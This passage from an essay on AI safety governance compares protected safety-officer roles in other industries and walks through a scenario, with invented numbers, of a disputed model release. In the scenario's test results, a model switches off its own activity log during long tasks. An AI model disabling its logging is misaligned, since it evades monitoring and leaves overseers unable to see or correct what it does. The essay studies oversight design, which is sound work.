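By early December OpenAI had not kept the promise, and one of its own assessors had said so. OpenAI may still keep it, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027.

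The terms do include some good protections. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly, so the committee will get some evidence that has not passed through OpenAI's executives.

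### Three models from other industries

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance department that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources to do its job. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about serious risks. The company must give regulators this person's name and may not remove them without the management body's approval.

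This protection depends on the management body, and when Elon Musk was Twitter's sole director, he could have approved the removal himself. But the European Commission enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches of the Act, including the misleading design of its paid verification badge.

German law provides a closer match for dangerous technology. Under sections 58a to 58d of the Federal Immission Control Act, operators of certain hazardous plants must appoint a hazardous incident officer. The officer inspects the plant regularly, reports defects and dangerous malfunctions to the operator immediately, and writes an annual report. The operator must ask for the officer's opinion on investments and new processes that could affect safety, early enough to take it into account. An officer who disagrees with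 the plant's manager can go to the company's top management, which must give reasons if it rejects the officer's proposal.

The operator may not penalise the officer for doing the job. If the officer is an employee, the operator can dismiss them only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice. This protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. The authorities can demand a replacement if the officer lacks the necessary expertise or reliability.

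A similar rule for AI would probably have required OpenAI to consult its officer before it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, because the duty to consult is not limited to product launches. But the German officer has no general power to shut down a plant. The operator may give the officer authority to deal with dangerous malfunctions, but does not have to. The officer also has no duty to tell the authorities about a danger, because the operator is responsible for reporting accidents.

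Some Boeing employees have more power. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, lets them decide on its behalf whether part of an aircraft's design meets the agency's rules. Boeing pays them, but they can hold up certification by refusing to approve the design.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In one of several investigations that followed, the House transportation committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was certifying the aircraft. Among the certifying employees who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that some certifying employees knew a cockpit warning did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft and did not tell the FAA. In August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, alleging that managers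 had pressured certifying employees at its South Carolina factory, which made a different aircraft.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom Boeing selects for this work and give them an adviser at the agency. The law also bars supervisors from interfering with these employees' decisions. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

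These employees had official authority and a regulator's backing, but many still felt pressure. An AI safety officer would have a harder job, because a frontier model has to meet few detailed rules, while an aircraft has to meet thousands.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Access to models or equipment | Power to stop | Duty to report outside | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
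| Internal audit chief | Board | Board | Broad, if the board insists | None | None; reports to the board | The board |
| Named officer in Anthropic's proposal | Company | Company | None specified | None | Company certifies compliance publicly | Attorney general |
| Monitoring executive in the EU code | Company | Company | Enough information and computing power for the job | None specified | Company reports to the EU's AI Office | European Commission |
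| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Their employer, with OpenAI's approval | Their employer; OpenAI controls access | Selected models, tests and records | None | Most publish reports, with redactions | Nobody; Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Head of compliance, Digital Services Act | Company | Company, with the management body's approval | Enough resources for the job | None | Must cooperate with regulators | European Commission |
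| German hazardous incident officer | Operator | Operator, for serious cause only | Regular plant inspections | Only if the operator delegates it | None; reports to the operator | State authorities |
| Certifying employees at Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing, but supervisors may not interfere | Designs they certify | Can withhold approval | Act for the FAA; Boeing must pass on complaints of interference | FAA |

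Only the Boeing employees have both a regulator's approval and the power to delay something. The German officer has the best job security. A new role could combine these features with appointment by a board committee, as at Facebook, but even that officer could lose a dispute over a launch.

### A disputed release

Suppose a developer has a protected safety officer whom only a committee of independent directors can appoint or remove. The officer can delay a release by up to 48 hours. If the committee then allows the release over the officer's objection, the officer must tell a regulator within 24 hours. The company plans to launch a model at 9 a.m. on Thursday. All the numbers are invented.

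Suppose a tester finds that a model switched off its own activity log in 4 of 2,000 long tasks, or 0.2%. Customers are likely to run a million such tasks a day, so there would be about 2,000 failures daily. The tester's manager suspects a fault in the test and wants to investigate before telling the safety officer. If company rules let the manager decide when to tell the officer, the officer may not find out until after the launch. OpenAI's June alert reached only the responders on call.

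**Monday, 3 p.m.** The rules require testers to copy the officer on such results, so the officer sees it and asks for the records.

By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, engineers have adjusted the model, and it has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is worse than the rate they were trying to fix. The officer wants 15,000 clean runs, enough to show that the rate is below about 0.02%. At 500 runs an hour, the test would take 30 hours and could finish on Wednesday afternoon, but the launch team has reserved the chips.

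The officer finally gets the chips at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. The test will now finish at 9 p.m. on Thursday, twelve hours after the planned launch, so the officer delays the release until 9 a.m. on Saturday. If the officer had no authority to delay releases, the company would have launched before anyone knew the result. The delay would have been unnecessary if the officer had also had a right to computing power.

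By 9 p.m. on Thursday, the model has failed twice in 15,000 runs. At that rate it would switch off its log about 130 times a day, far fewer than 2,000, but the company's framework doesn't set an acceptable rate.

At 10 a.m. on Friday, the committee's five part-time directors meet by video. A rival released a similar model overnight. The chief executive says customers are leaving and most of the failures are probably harmless. The officer says nobody has had time to find out what the model did while its log was off. The directors have no staff of their own to check either claim.

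They also need to know what happens if they can't agree. If the delay ends automatically on Saturday, the chief executive only has to keep them talking until then, whereas a delay that continues until a majority lifts it would require the chief executive to persuade a majority.

At 3 p.m. on Friday, the committee votes three to two to launch. The officer notifies the regulator at 6 p.m., after its office has closed for the weekend.

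The regulator reads the notice at 9 a.m. on Monday. By then, the model has been available for 48 hours and has probably switched off its log about 270 times.

Nobody punished the officer, and everyone followed the rules. To improve the design, the company could reserve computing power for the officer, set a limit for this kind of failure in advance and give the committee a small technical staff. The law could also require the company to notify the regulator at least one working day before it launches over the officer's objection. The regulator would need someone who could understand the notice, and the power to act on it that day.

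### Objections

Management may capture the officer, a risk Schuett acknowledges for internal audit. Boeing's managers, for example, could influence certifying employees without firing them. Company shares add another conflict, because an officer who holds many of them before a public offering will also want the launch to go well. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A board committee could apply the same rule to an inside officer by setting the officer's salary itself and paying it in cash.

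Outside evaluators can also depend on the developers they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets the broader access it hopes for next year.

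Delay is a weaker objection. If major models come out every 110 days, delaying each by 48 hours would take up less than 2% of the time between releases. A delay could still hurt the developer in a week when a rival launches, which is a good reason to limit how long the officer can act alone. System and governance audits need not delay a launch, because auditors can do them between releases.

Secrecy is a harder problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment illustrate. An inside officer avoids some of this problem because the company already trusts the officer with its secrets. For outside evaluators, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and access that expires after a set time. These arrangements help them see the evidence, but the public still has to trust their account of it. A regulator with the right to read the full report would be a better check.

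There may also be too few qualified people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, so money is probably not the main constraint. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding something, and many of them already work for the developers. A company that appoints its best alignment researcher as safety officer also loses some of that person's research. But much of the work needs more ordinary skills, and companies could start with tasks such as checking whether monitors are on and whether staff answered an alert.

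The last objection is that an officer can make a risky release look safe. PwC's favourable assessment of Facebook's privacy controls and the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX both had this effect. A respected officer with no real power could be worse than none, because directors and regulators might stop asking questions. Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability, but a company under pressure will be tempted to point to them.

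The officer can limit this danger by stating what they tested, what remains unknown and whether they objected to the launch, rather than certifying that a model is "safe". Mowshowitz quotes a similar commitment from Apollo, whose reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess. An officer inside the company would need a legal right to publish such a statement, because the company has the most reason to suppress it when the officer has objected.
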